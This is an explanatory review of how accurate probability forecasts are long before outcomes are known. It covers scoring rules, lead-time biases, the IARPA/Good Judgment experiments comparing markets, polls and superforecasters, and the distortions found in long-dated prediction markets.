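# How well forecasting methods do long before the outcome, when evidence is thin

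## What an early forecast is and how its accuracy is measured

A probability forecast gives the probability of an event before anyone knows the outcome. A forecaster might give a 30% chance that a government falls this year, or a 5% chance that another country tests a nuclear weapon within a decade. Weather services have issued such forecasts for generations. Since the 1980s psychologists, economists and intelligence agencies have also made them about politics, war and technology. They have learned a good deal about who forecasts well over weeks or months, but much less about forecasts made years ahead. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored a large forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Its median question stayed open for 82 days, according to *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024).

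Lead time is the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. One question can produce forecasts at many lead times, because people revise their answers as the date approaches. Forecasters know the lead time from the start for scheduled events, such as an election or the release of a quarterly growth figure, but not for unscheduled ones, such as an eruption, a war or a technological breakthrough, which can come on any day or never. Hoga and Lehmann (2026) draw this distinction in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, and it matters a great deal for scoring.

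Early forecasts usually rest on thin evidence, because little is known yet about the event itself, few similar events have happened before, or both. A forecaster looking three years ahead to a US presidential election can draw on many past elections but has no candidates, polls or economic figures for this one. Someone forecasting an eruption of more than 100 cubic kilometres has readings from instruments on many volcanoes but only a handful of comparable eruptions in the historical record. Waiting brings more information about the event but does little to supply a missing base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened in a comparable group of cases. Forecasts of a new AI capability some years away tend to have both problems.

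### Who supplies the number

In a prediction market, traders supply a probability without ever stating one. They buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of $0.30 reads as a chance of about 30%. They make money, or play money on some exchanges, by buying contracts that turn out to have been too cheap. Trading also does the combining, since anyone who thinks the price too low pushes it up by buying. Some exchanges simply match buyers with sellers, which works badly when few people turn up. Others use the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, under which an automated market maker always quotes a price:

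price of "yes" = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

Here Y and N are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares that traders have bought, and b sets how far each purchase moves the price. With b at 250, as in the IARPA tournament, buying 100 "yes" shares in a new market moves the price from 50 cents to about 60. Prices are least reliable as probabilities when settlement is far off, because the bias in prices changes with the time left. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) reviews earlier research on this pattern.

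A prediction poll asks people for probabilities, scores them for accuracy and combines their answers with a formula. The Good Judgment Project, the research team that won the IARPA tournament, ran the best-known one. Participants received gift certificates of $150 to $250 a season for taking part, and were recognized for accuracy on a leaderboard. The top 2% each season became "superforecasters", who then worked together in small teams. To combine answers, the project kept only the more recent forecasts, gave people with good records more weight (up to about 16 times that of the median forecaster), and pushed the average away from 50% with the formula p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a). With a at 1.5, an average of 70% becomes 78%. The reason for this adjustment is that each person has only part of the evidence, so a plain average is too close to 50%. A superforecaster panel can also answer questions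 about 2050, but its members were selected for their accuracy on questions that lasted a few months.

Expert surveys poll specialists, usually once, and the organisers report a median or a mean. Nobody normally scores the answers. A rare exception is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, in which Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues checked predictions over periods of up to 25 years. The label "expert" is also loose. They applied it to people with postgraduate training in a relevant discipline who saw the topic as central to their professional identity, and acknowledged that this was a crude test.

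A statistical model bases its forecast on past data. The modeller chooses a data series and a form for the model, such as a steady growth rate (trend extrapolation) or a constant number of wars per decade. This choice depends on human judgement, and it matters more the further ahead the model forecasts. The modeller then picks the parameters that would have earned the best average score on past outcomes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes model fitting in this way. Researchers often average several models. A newer method uses AI forecasters, which are language models that search for information and then state a probability. Researchers score them much as they score the members of a poll.

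### Scoring a probability

A forecasting question resolves when its outcome is settled under rules fixed in advance, and many old predictions could never be resolved. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a grant-maker's review of past exercises, gives an example of each kind. A 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 could be checked, and it was about ten parts per million too high. A 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would come into use between 1972 and 1988 could not be checked, because it didn't define "reliable". Most of the old exercises also lacked stated probabilities, so we can't tell whether a wrong prediction was overconfident or was reasonably considered unlikely when it was made.

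The usual measure of a probability forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) added up the squared gaps for both "happens" and "does not happen", so the original scale runs from 0 to 2. Atanasov and colleagues, like many others, still use that scale. For yes-or-no questions, its scores are double those used here.

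Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to shade their views. Squaring the gap achieves this. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The unsquared gap is not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believed 70% would get the best expected score by saying 100%.

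The log score is also strictly proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and it penalizes confident errors far more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log score is 4.61. If the forecast was 0.01%, the Brier score is barely higher, at 0.9998, but the log score doubles to 9.21. A forecast of 0% scores 1 on the Brier score and infinity on the log score. People often disagree about whether the risk of a rare catastrophe is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, and the choice of score can determine which forecaster looks better.

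Suppose 20 events could happen and two of them do. The table compares three ways of forecasting them.

| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for all 20 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0 | infinite |
| 10% for all 20 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 50% for the two that happen, 5% for the other 18 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.090 | 0.115 |

The no-change forecast, a baseline that assumes the present state will persist, gives 0% in every case, and the base-rate forecast gives 10%. Their Brier scores differ by only 0.01, which is typical when change is rare, so a small Brier score is not in itself a sign of skill.

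The two middle columns show two components of the score. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that events given 20% happen about 20% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. It is measured by grouping forecasts by stated probability and averaging the squared differences between each group's actual frequency and the overall base rate. The Brier score equals calibration error, minus discrimination, plus the difficulty of the questions, which is the base rate × (1 − the base rate), here 0.09 for every forecaster.

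The forecaster in the last row discriminates perfectly, and the remaining 0.027 is all calibration error, because both of the 50% events happened and none of the 5% events did. If 50% and 5% were the true chances, this score was lucky, since the expected score would have been 0.068. Twenty questions are far too few to tell luck from skill, since telling a true frequency of 70% from one of 60% with reasonable confidence takes about 80 independent outcomes.

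Good calibration does not by itself make a forecast informative. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, gives the example of a market that prices every sports match at 50%. Since one side always wins, the market would be perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Decker was responding to a study by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues of about one million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The study found that events given a p% chance happened about p% of the time, as Tabarrok (2026) summarised in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. An earlier abstract of the study, *The knowability of the future*, adds that calibration emerges early, when information is scarce. That is an achievement, since many people's early guesses are badly off, but a price that stays near the base rate until news arrives would also be well calibrated.

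Discrimination often separates good forecasters from ordinary ones. In the last season of the IARPA tournament, the superforecaster polls and the ordinary team polls were almost equally well calibrated, with calibration errors of 0.009 and 0.008 on the 0-to-2 scale. The superforecaster polls had better discrimination, 0.44 against 0.37, which accounts for their better Brier score of 0.18 against 0.25.

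A score therefore needs to be compared with a baseline. A common way to do this is the skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's. With the base rate as the baseline, the last forecaster in the table has a skill score of 0.70, the no-change forecast is below zero, and a perfect forecaster would get 1. The example's 10% base rate is a little unfair because it was known only afterwards, and a real forecaster has to estimate it from earlier cases. Estimated baselines can still be hard to beat. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) reports a case where prediction markets did worse than such baselines.

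### Why a perfect early forecaster still scores worse

Setting p equal to q in the formula above leaves q(1 − q). Even a forecaster who states the correct probability has this expected error, because the outcome is scored as 0 or 1 and the forecast lies between them. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score is the average of p(1 − p). *Calibeating* (2022) calculates the same quantity from recorded forecasts, as the variance of outcomes within each group of equal forecasts, and calls it refinement.

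Two years before a set of two-candidate elections, with no candidates chosen, a good forecaster may have nothing better than 50% for each race, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A month before the vote, polls might justify 80% for one side in each race, which lowers the expected score to 0.16. On the eve of the vote, the forecast might be 95% and the expected score 0.0475. The forecaster is equally good on all three dates, and the score improves only because more information is available.

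How much the score can improve depends on how far the news moves the forecast. Suppose the chance of a treaty is 20%, and a summit next month will either raise it to 60% (with probability one third) or reduce it to 0. Before the summit, the uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p), is 0.16. Afterwards it will be 0.24 or 0, which averages 0.08, so the expected reduction is 0.08. The average squared movement of the forecast is also 0.08. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, prove that the two are equal in expectation for anyone who updates rationally. Forecasts that swing for months without getting closer to 0 or 1 are therefore a warning sign of irrational updating, as are forecasts that move closer to 0 or 1 when nothing has happened.

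In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a test of language models on live market questions, the Brier scores of both the models and the markets generally improved as the outcome approached. A worse score at a long lead time therefore doesn't show that a forecaster is worse. The useful comparison is with the baseline at the same lead time, or with another method answering the same questions on the same day.

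### Risk that adds up over the years

Many long-range questions ask whether something will happen at least once before a date. If the chance in a single year is f and the years are independent, the chance over T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A 1% yearly risk compounds to 9.6% over ten years and 63.4% over a century. Tetlock and colleagues describe two mistaken shortcuts for calculating the risk over a century. Adding the yearly risks gives 100%, and averaging them gives 1%. People more often guess too low, giving long-range probabilities that barely differ from their short-range ones.

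The formula can also convert a survey answer into a yearly risk. If the risk is constant, a 50% chance that a technology arrives within ten years implies a 6.7% chance each year. But constant risk and independence are both strong assumptions. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to a yearly risk of 2% and a yearly risk of zero. The average risk is 1% in the first year, but the risk over a century is about 43%, because each year without the event is evidence that the risk is zero. Forecasters are normally this unsure about the rate when an event has never happened.

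A cumulative question, which asks whether an event will happen by a given date, does not always get harder as the period gets longer. For an event with a 1% yearly risk, the no-change forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.01 over one year and 0.634 over a century. The expected score of a forecaster who knows the true risk also gets worse at first, but it improves once the cumulative chance passes 50%, at about 69 years. The rule that scores improve as news arrives applies to one question followed through time, not to comparisons between questions of different lengths.

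### Traps in comparing accuracy by lead time

Pooling a platform's forecasts and comparing their scores by lead time can mislead, because long questions are about different things from short ones. A difference in scores may mostly reflect a difference in topics. The mix of topics can vary widely between kinds of question. In Hoga and Lehmann's data from Metaculus, a public platform that awards points for accuracy, elections made up 25.3% of forecasts on scheduled events and 2.8% of those on unscheduled ones, while technology made up 3.2% and 10.5%. Gneiting and Raftery give the same warning about weather forecasts, because some places and seasons are more predictable than others. Scoring the same questions at several lead times avoids the problem, provided none drops out along the way.

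For unscheduled events, the closing date of a question can depend on the outcome. If a question asks whether something will happen by 2030 and closes in 2027, it usually closed because the answer was yes. Grouping forecasts by the time between the forecast and the answer therefore makes events that happened overrepresented at short lead times. Grouping them by the time left until the deadline avoids this bias.

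The same mechanism distorts any forecasting record checked before all its deadlines have passed. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events with a forecaster who knew every probability exactly. Checked early, these probabilities seemed too low, because the record included events that had already happened but not those still pending. On Metaculus, only 35 of 2,018 resolved questions had a deadline after the data were collected, yet including them raised the observed frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points for the same forecasts. Leaving out every question whose deadline has not passed, even if it has already resolved, removes this bias. In a field such as AI, this excludes some of the most striking results, which are milestones reached years before their deadlines.

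Forecasters may also have an incentive to overstate the chance that something will happen soon. A question about an unscheduled event can resolve "yes" early but "no" only at the deadline, so forecasters who prefer quick rewards gain by raising their forecasts. Hoga and Lehmann calculate that if the true chance is P, the chance of an early "yes" is e, and the forecaster values an early reward by a fraction r more than a late one, the best report is (P + er) / (1 + er). On Metaculus, events given 25% happened 23.2% of the time when scheduled and 17.1% when unscheduled, and the gap remained when Hoga and Lehmann balanced the topics and compared each forecaster only with themselves. Impatience seems to be only part of the explanation. For the formula to turn 17.1% into 25%, forecasters would have to value early points over 60% more than late ones, which is a lot for points with no cash value.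 A habit of overestimating the chance of change would produce the same gap. This bias makes forecasts too high, while checking them early makes them look too low, so the two errors can partly cancel in a careless analysis.

Forecasts also go out of date. In the IARPA tournament, if a forecaster did not return to a question, the daily score kept counting their last forecast. The combined forecast dropped old answers, and for ordinary teams it kept only the most recent 20%. A market price can also be out of date if nobody has traded recently. People rarely visit distant questions, so comparing two methods on them can become a comparison of their rules for discarding old forecasts.

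Finally, outcomes can move together, so a set of questions may provide less evidence than its size suggests. If the outcomes of 20 questions have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the average outcome is about as uncertain as it would be with three independent questions. This is a particular problem for forecasts about AI, since a single general improvement in the models can settle dozens of questions within a few months. A forecaster can then get dozens of questions right through one lucky guess about that improvement, or dozens wrong through one misjudgment.

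## Experiments that set markets, polls and superforecasters against each other

Researchers can avoid several of these traps by giving two methods the same questions on the same days and randomly assigning forecasters to each. The first large experiments of this kind came out of the IARPA tournament. By 2010 IARPA was running classified prediction markets in which intelligence staff with access to secret material placed bets, according to *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*. In 2011 it opened a contest to the public. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) describes how five university-based teams, each with its own platform and volunteers, worked on the same set of questions. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that after the second year IARPA funded only the University of Pennsylvania team.

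That team was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. It recruited through professional societies, alumni associations and word of mouth, required a bachelor's degree, and gave each recruit about two hours of psychological and political-knowledge tests. The tournament ran for four seasons of about nine months each. Its questions included whether India or Brazil would become a permanent member of the UN Security Council before March 2015, and whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* explains that most questions resolved within 12 months, which allowed IARPA to check the forecasts. Only a quarter stayed open for more than 153 days.

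The choice of questions limits the results in two other ways. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) cites an interview with a superforecaster who said the organisers picked questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%. The tournament therefore provides little evidence about forecasts of very unlikely events. The project also had no statistical models for most of the questions, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, so its experiments compare ways of using human judgement with one another.

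All Brier scores in this section are on the original 0-to-2 scale, on which someone who always says 50% scores 0.5 on yes-or-no questions.

### Markets against polls

Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues ran the central experiment, published as *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to either a prediction market or a prediction poll and collected forecasts on 261 events over two seasons. Market traders bought from and sold to one another with play money in a continuous double auction. Poll participants stated probabilities, either alone or in teams. The researchers ranked traders by earnings and poll participants by Brier score. Teams had up to 15 members, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. Members could share information and arguments, but each gave a separate forecast and they did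 not have to agree.

In both seasons the market price was more accurate than the plain average of the poll answers. Team polls beat the market once the researchers combined the answers with their algorithm. The polls cut errors by a moderate 10% to 20%, Atanasov wrote in the Scientific American article *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*.

The polls' advantage over the market was largest at the start of long questions. Team polls did better than the market when the outcome was months away, and the two were roughly tied in the last few weeks, as Atanasov and colleagues restated in their 2024 follow-up. Because the comparison was randomised and used identical questions, it is stronger evidence on lead time than most of the field has.

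Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in knowledge, motivation and everything else that the researchers did not measure. Without it, bettors on a betting site may know more than people answering a survey, and nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the method. Here the difference must come from the method or from chance. But the winning method combined team discussion, feedback on accuracy and an algorithm, while the market had no teams. The market's traders also numbered in the hundreds and played for prestige, and Atanasov acknowledged in Scientific American that thousands of traders with real money at stake might have done better.

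### How the algorithm combines forecasts

The algorithm matters because the plain average of the same answers was less accurate than the market. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) measured what each step of the algorithm adds, using 113 yes-or-no questions that were open for an average of 102 days. They had fixed the algorithm's settings in advance, using data from earlier seasons. The plain average of everyone's stated probabilities scored 0.283.

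1. Drop old forecasts, keeping only the most recent 20%. The score improved to 0.249.
2. Weight people by their record. The algorithm scores each person on the questions that have already resolved and assigns a weight from 0.1 for the worst to 1 for the best, then raises the weight to the fourth power. Someone with a weight of 0.5 therefore counts for a sixteenth as much as the best forecaster. The score improved to 0.217.
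3. Push the average away from 50%. With the exponent a in the earlier formula set at 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. The score improved to 0.210.

The second step also gives more influence to people who update their forecasts often. Atanasov found that a record on about twenty questions is enough to identify the better forecasters, and that people who rated themselves experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than people who rated themselves modestly.

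One reason for the third step is that each person has only part of the evidence. Dana and colleagues add that random error tends to pull individual estimates toward the middle of the scale, because a probability near 0 or 1 has more room to be wrong in one direction than in the other. The third step brings the smallest gain of the three and is the most disputed. Kokotajlo cites an expert who believed, from later data, that its success in the tournament was a fluke. He adds that one would expect such a step to bring small gains most of the time and large losses occasionally. For instance, with the exponent at 2, a crowd average of 20% becomes 6%, which improves the score from 0.08 to 0.007 if the event does not happen and worsens it from 1.28 to 1.77 if it does.

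A variant of the algorithm averages log odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), instead of probabilities. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, call this the project's most successful rule. For superforecasters in the last season, though, the two versions scored almost the same, 0.157 and 0.156.

The first two steps have also worked outside politics. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* reports that, on 54 questions about infectious disease, a crowd's plain average scored 0.331, the average of the most recent 30% of forecasts scored 0.276, and a full algorithm of the same kind scored 0.245. Chance was 0.465. No individual forecaster beat the full algorithm.

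### The same people as traders and as respondents

The 2017 experiment compared different people using different methods, whereas Dana and colleagues compared two answers from the same person. The project had randomly assigned 535 volunteers to a market, where they had to state the probability of the event, from 0 to 100, before each order went through. Each trader therefore saw the same prices when placing the order and stating the probability.

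The market price scored 0.227 and the combined beliefs 0.210 (lower is better), a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). A simple average of the two also scored 0.210, and its improvement on the price was more reliable (p = 0.004). This combination beat the price on 85% of the questions. The traders evidently had information that the price did not reflect, and they reported it even though they had no financial reason to state their beliefs carefully. The gain is small, about the same as assigning 67.6% instead of 66.3% to the correct answer.

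The study has the most detailed breakdown by time of any in this group. In the table, each question counts equally, whatever its length.

| Brier score | Market price | Combined beliefs | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the question's life | 0.271 | 0.232 | 0.240 |
| Second half | 0.185 | 0.191 | 0.181 |

A regression on the daily scores gives a similar result. Just before resolution, in a market with no gap between buying and selling prices, the price scored better than stated beliefs by 0.042. That advantage shrank by 0.014 for each additional month to resolution, so the two methods did equally well at about three months. When Dana and colleagues simulated adding beliefs to prices for only the first 30 days of each question, which made up 30% of the days, they obtained about half the gain from adding them throughout.

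The study leaves open why prices were less accurate than beliefs early on, and neither of two possible explanations fits well. A common explanation is that traders don't want to tie up their funds in a distant bet on a likely event, which leaves long shots overpriced. That should show up as poor calibration, but most of the early gap was in discrimination, where beliefs scored 0.283 and prices 0.249 (higher is better). The calibration errors were 0.014 for beliefs and 0.021 for prices. Informed traders may also have placed early orders and found nobody to trade with, but adding the beliefs attached to those unmatched orders did not improve accuracy. Both methods overestimated the chance of change early on. Events priced at 41% to 50% in the first half happened only about a quarter of the time.

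Traders could see the market price when they stated their beliefs, so the price may have influenced those beliefs. The experiment shows that asking traders for their beliefs adds information to a market, but it cannot show how well the same people would have forecast without seeing a market.

### A better market and a better crowd

Part of the market's early weakness came from its format. In the third season the project randomly assigned 664 people to a double auction and 679 to a market with Hanson's automated market maker. Atanasov and colleagues report that the automated market scored 0.211 on 147 questions and the auction a worse 0.245. Their fitted model put the gap at 0.043 when a question opened and 0.009 when it resolved. The auction did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders. Few people trade on a distant question, the thin order book discourages others, and the price stops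 moving. However, the gap stayed roughly constant when they measured time in calendar days left instead of as a share of the question's life.

In the fourth season, the researchers compared this improved market with team polls, using both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, on 136 questions.

| Brier score | Prediction market | Team poll with algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters (404 and 430 people) | 0.215 | 0.203 |
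| Superforecasters (122 and 139 people) | 0.173 | 0.156 |

Using superforecasters improved the score by about 21%, while the choice between a market and a poll made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.13). The number of forecasters mattered little, since a plain average of just two of the ten superforecaster teams, 24 to 28 people, still beat the full algorithm applied to all 430 ordinary forecasters. Pushing the superforecaster market's prices away from 50%, by the same amount as in the superforecaster polls, improved its score from 0.173 to 0.161 and closed most of the gap with the poll. The same adjustment had not helped prices in the study by Dana and colleagues, so it is hard to recommend as a general correction for markets.

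This comparison relied less on random assignment than the earlier ones. The project randomly assigned ordinary forecasters to markets or polls but let returning superforecasters choose, and 85 of the 107 who had worked in the superforecaster polls stayed there. New superforecasters mostly remained in the kind of system where they had qualified. The near tie between elite markets and elite polls is therefore weaker evidence than the near tie between the ordinary crowds. Superforecasters also got elite teammates and, after each season, expenses-paid workshops, so the 21% combines the effect of selecting good forecasters with the effect of these benefits.

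Atanasov and colleagues break accuracy down by time left before the outcome only for the two kinds of market. They do not do this for the comparisons a reader with a long-range question would most want, which are superforecasters against ordinary forecasters and the automated market against the polls.

### Superforecasters many months ahead

Mellers, Stone and colleagues, in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), report that superforecasters, the top 2% the project named each season, kept their high accuracy two years in a row, over hundreds of questions. They attribute this to ability, task-specific skills, motivation and the enriched setting of the elite teams, and conclude that the project partly discovered superforecasters and partly created them. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next,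 though some must have been lucky when they were chosen, and lucky forecasters should do worse the next year.

*Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, gives the best-known comparison of lead times. It reports that over the four years, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Kokotajlo points out that this three-to-one ratio may not hold for other kinds of question, because information goes out of date at different speeds, from days for weather data to decades for climate data.

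Superforecasters also did better than the public after the tournament. Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, compared 219 superforecasters with 14,179 members of a public forecasting site on 108 questions that were open for 214 days on average. He scored only forecasts made on the same question on the same day. Superforecasters averaged 0.166 and the public 0.259, where lower is better. Combining each group's forecasts improved the scores to 0.146 and 0.195. On every day up to 300 days before resolution, superforecasters had a smaller average error than the public had 30 days before resolution.

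Karvetski wrote this for Good Judgment Inc, which sells superforecasters' predictions, and the study is an observational comparison of a selected group with anyone who signed up. The 300-day result also needs care because it covers only long questions, which may have been easier than the short ones. Both groups answered the same questions, so the ranking at each point is fair. It is much less certain how fast either group's accuracy falls as lead time grows, and Karvetski compares neither group with a base-rate or no-change forecast.

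People often cite superforecasters' margin of about 30% over intelligence analysts with classified information. The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market inside the intelligence community. In a seminar that Kokotajlo quotes, Tetlock said the Good Judgment Project beat that market by 25% or 30%, about the same margin by which superforecasters beat the project's own market of volunteers. If the project's combined forecasts were about as accurate as its superforecasters', classified information gave the analysts little advantage over the volunteers, and some of superforecasters' margin over the analysts could come from polling instead of trading.

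### From one year to five

None of these experiments has a lead time of five years, and extending their trends that far gives absurd results. If the market's disadvantage in the study by Dana and colleagues kept growing by 0.014 a month, market prices would score 0.80 worse than stated beliefs after five years, even though a market stuck at 50% would have a total score of only 0.5. The gap has to stop growing at some point. It may well shrink, because every sensible method should move toward the base rate as evidence gets thinner, so the methods should converge. The data end within a year, so they cannot show when this happens.

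The winning algorithm also depends on information that distant questions don't provide. In the study by Dana and colleagues, dropping old forecasts gave nearly half of the algorithm's total gain, but this helps only if news has made the old forecasts worse. Weighting people by skill requires resolved questions. If every question had taken five years to resolve, the project would have had no accuracy scores for five years and could not have identified any superforecasters before the tournament ended. Anyone who uses superforecasters for long-range questions is assuming that skill on short-range questions carries over.

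There is some evidence for that assumption. People who did well on the project's short questions tended to do well on its medium and long ones too, and a single underlying ability accounted for much of the variation in accuracy. But the long questions were still tournament questions, and going from two months to ten is a much smaller step than going from ten months to a decade. Over a decade, forecasters get no feedback and may be relying on a theory of how politics or technology develops instead of reading the news closely. Tetlock and Gardner wrote that they knew of no evidence that anyone can make geopolitical or economic predictions ten years ahead, beyond the very obvious.

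The subject matter also limits the results. Most tournament questions asked whether a government, an army or a central bank would do a particular thing by a certain date, and such questions have many roughly comparable precedents. In a randomised test, probability training that taught forecasters to look for comparable cases, among other techniques, improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. Using comparable cases was the only taught principle associated with better forecasts. Researchers have since asked superforecasters about events decades away that have no close precedent, most prominently in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Comparable cases are much harder to find for such events.

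## Prediction markets months and years before the outcome

The traders in the IARPA markets used play money, so a bet on a distant question only tied up play money they could have used for other bets. On an exchange that takes real money, anyone who buys a contract five years before it settles also gives up what that money would have earned elsewhere. Economists have predicted how these lost earnings should distort prices, and prices on several exchanges have roughly matched their predictions. It is less clear how much of the distortion comes from the lost earnings, and there is very little evidence from contracts that took more than two years to settle.

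### A good bet can be a poor investment

A trader who buys a contract at $0.50 and believes the event has a 60% chance of happening expects to gain $0.10, or 20% of her stake. Few investments are better if the contract settles tomorrow. If it settles in five years, a bond that yields 4% a year would earn more, 21.7%, with almost no risk. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) uses this example to introduce the problem.

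The bond overtakes the bet after about four years and eight months. A stock fund that earns 10% a year overtakes it in just under two years, though with more risk than the bond. If the outcome is further away than that, the trader can see that the price is wrong and still have no reason to correct it. She could take her profit sooner by selling once the price reaches $0.60, but it will rise that far only if other traders buy, and they have the same reason not to.

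If this cost kept equal numbers of buyers and sellers away, distant markets would be quiet but unbiased. The theory says that it doesn't.

### Why prices move towards 50 cents

Antweiler (2012) showed in *Long-Term Prediction Markets* that the cost of tying up money falls unequally on the two sides of a market because they put different amounts at risk. Buying "yes" at 20 cents ties up $0.20 per contract, while betting against the event ties up $0.80. A trader who pays 18 cents for a contract worth 20 expects a return of 11.1%. A trader who bets against a 20-cent contract worth only 18 pays $0.80 for something worth $0.82, a return of 2.5%. Both have spotted a two-cent error, but if the money could earn 4% a year elsewhere for two years, only the first bet is worth making. At low prices, the traders who would push the price down therefore leave first, and the price stays too high. At high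 prices, the traders who would push it up leave first, and it stays too low.

The cost of tying up money also limits how close traders will push prices to $0 or $1. In Antweiler's model, which Maresca sets out, money invested elsewhere at a yearly rate r for T years grows by a factor of e^(rT). A trader who wants only profit has no reason to bet against an event priced below 1 − e^(−rT), or to buy a contract priced above e^(−rT). With r at 4% and T at five years, those limits are 18 and 82 cents. Even a trader who is certain that the event won't happen gains nothing by paying 82 cents to receive $1 in five years, because investing the 82 cents at 4% would return the same amount. A contract on a one-in-a-thousand event could therefore stay at 15 cents without these traders bringing the price down.

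Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, impatient traders value $1 paid at settlement at only $1/β today, where β is above 1 and grows with the wait. A trader who thinks the event has probability q buys "yes" at price p if q > βp, and buys "no" if 1 − q > β(1 − p). Traders who meet neither condition don't trade. When β is 1.1, the thresholds are as follows.

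| Price of "yes" | Buys "yes" if belief is above | Buys "no" if belief is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 22% | 12% |
| 50 cents | 55% | 45% |
| 80 cents | 88% | 78% |

At 80 cents, the traders who stay out put the chance between 78% and 88%. Most of them think the contract is underpriced, so their absence removes more buyers than sellers and the price falls. At 20 cents, their absence removes more sellers than buyers and the price rises. The argument assumes that beliefs become more common moving from the price away from 50%, as they do when opinions form a single symmetric peak.

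A smaller bias exists even when traders don't have to wait for the outcome. If all traders have the same budget and bet all of it, the price can settle at 80 cents only when 80% of the money is on "yes". That means 80% of the traders think the chance is above 80%, so the typical trader is more confident than the price implies, and impatience widens this gap.

The model fails at prices near 0 and 1. With β at 1.1, it implies that nobody would buy at prices above 91 cents or bet against an event priced below 9 cents. But people do trade distant contracts at those prices, and Page and Clemen found such prices close to right. They suggest that these traders may enjoy the gamble or want to use the price to send a message to the public. If so, the prices of the least likely events depend on people with motives other than profit.

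Bettors and economists have long known this pattern as the favourite-longshot bias: prices are too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. Besides the cost of waiting, one possible cause is that people give small probabilities too much weight. They may also start by giving every listed outcome an equal chance and then adjust too little, an error that should be worse at long lead times, when they have little evidence. The cost of waiting probably isn't the only cause, since early prices in the IARPA markets overestimated the chance of change even though traders gave up no interest.

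### Election markets against polls and experts

The longest-running record comes from the Iowa Electronic Markets, a not-for-profit exchange that opened in 1988 and lets each trader risk at most $500. Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008), in *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, compared 964 national polls from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with the Iowa market's predictions at the time of how the two main parties would split the vote. The market was closer to the result 74% of the time, and it did significantly better than the polls in every election when more than 100 days remained.

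These contracts paid out according to each party's share of the vote, which in a presidential election is usually near 50%. A pull towards 50 cents causes little error there, so the Iowa record is weak evidence of how a market would price an event with a 5% chance. The 964 polls also covered only five elections.

The political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien raised another objection in 2008. A poll measures how people would vote today, while a market price is a forecast of how they will vote on election day. Early polls tend to overstate the leader's margin and are biased against incumbents, so anyone forecasting from them would correct for this first. If early leads had usually halved by election day, for example, a poll that put a candidate on 58% in June would imply a forecast of 54%. Erikson and Wlezien made these corrections for the elections from 1988 to 2004, and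 the polls then did better than the market, especially at picking the winner. But when David Rothschild corrected both the polls and the market prices for state-level races in 2008, the markets did better. Vaughan Williams and Reade (2016) review both studies in *Forecasting Elections*. Part of the Iowa market's early lead over polls comes from comparing its forecasts with polls that have not been corrected in this way.

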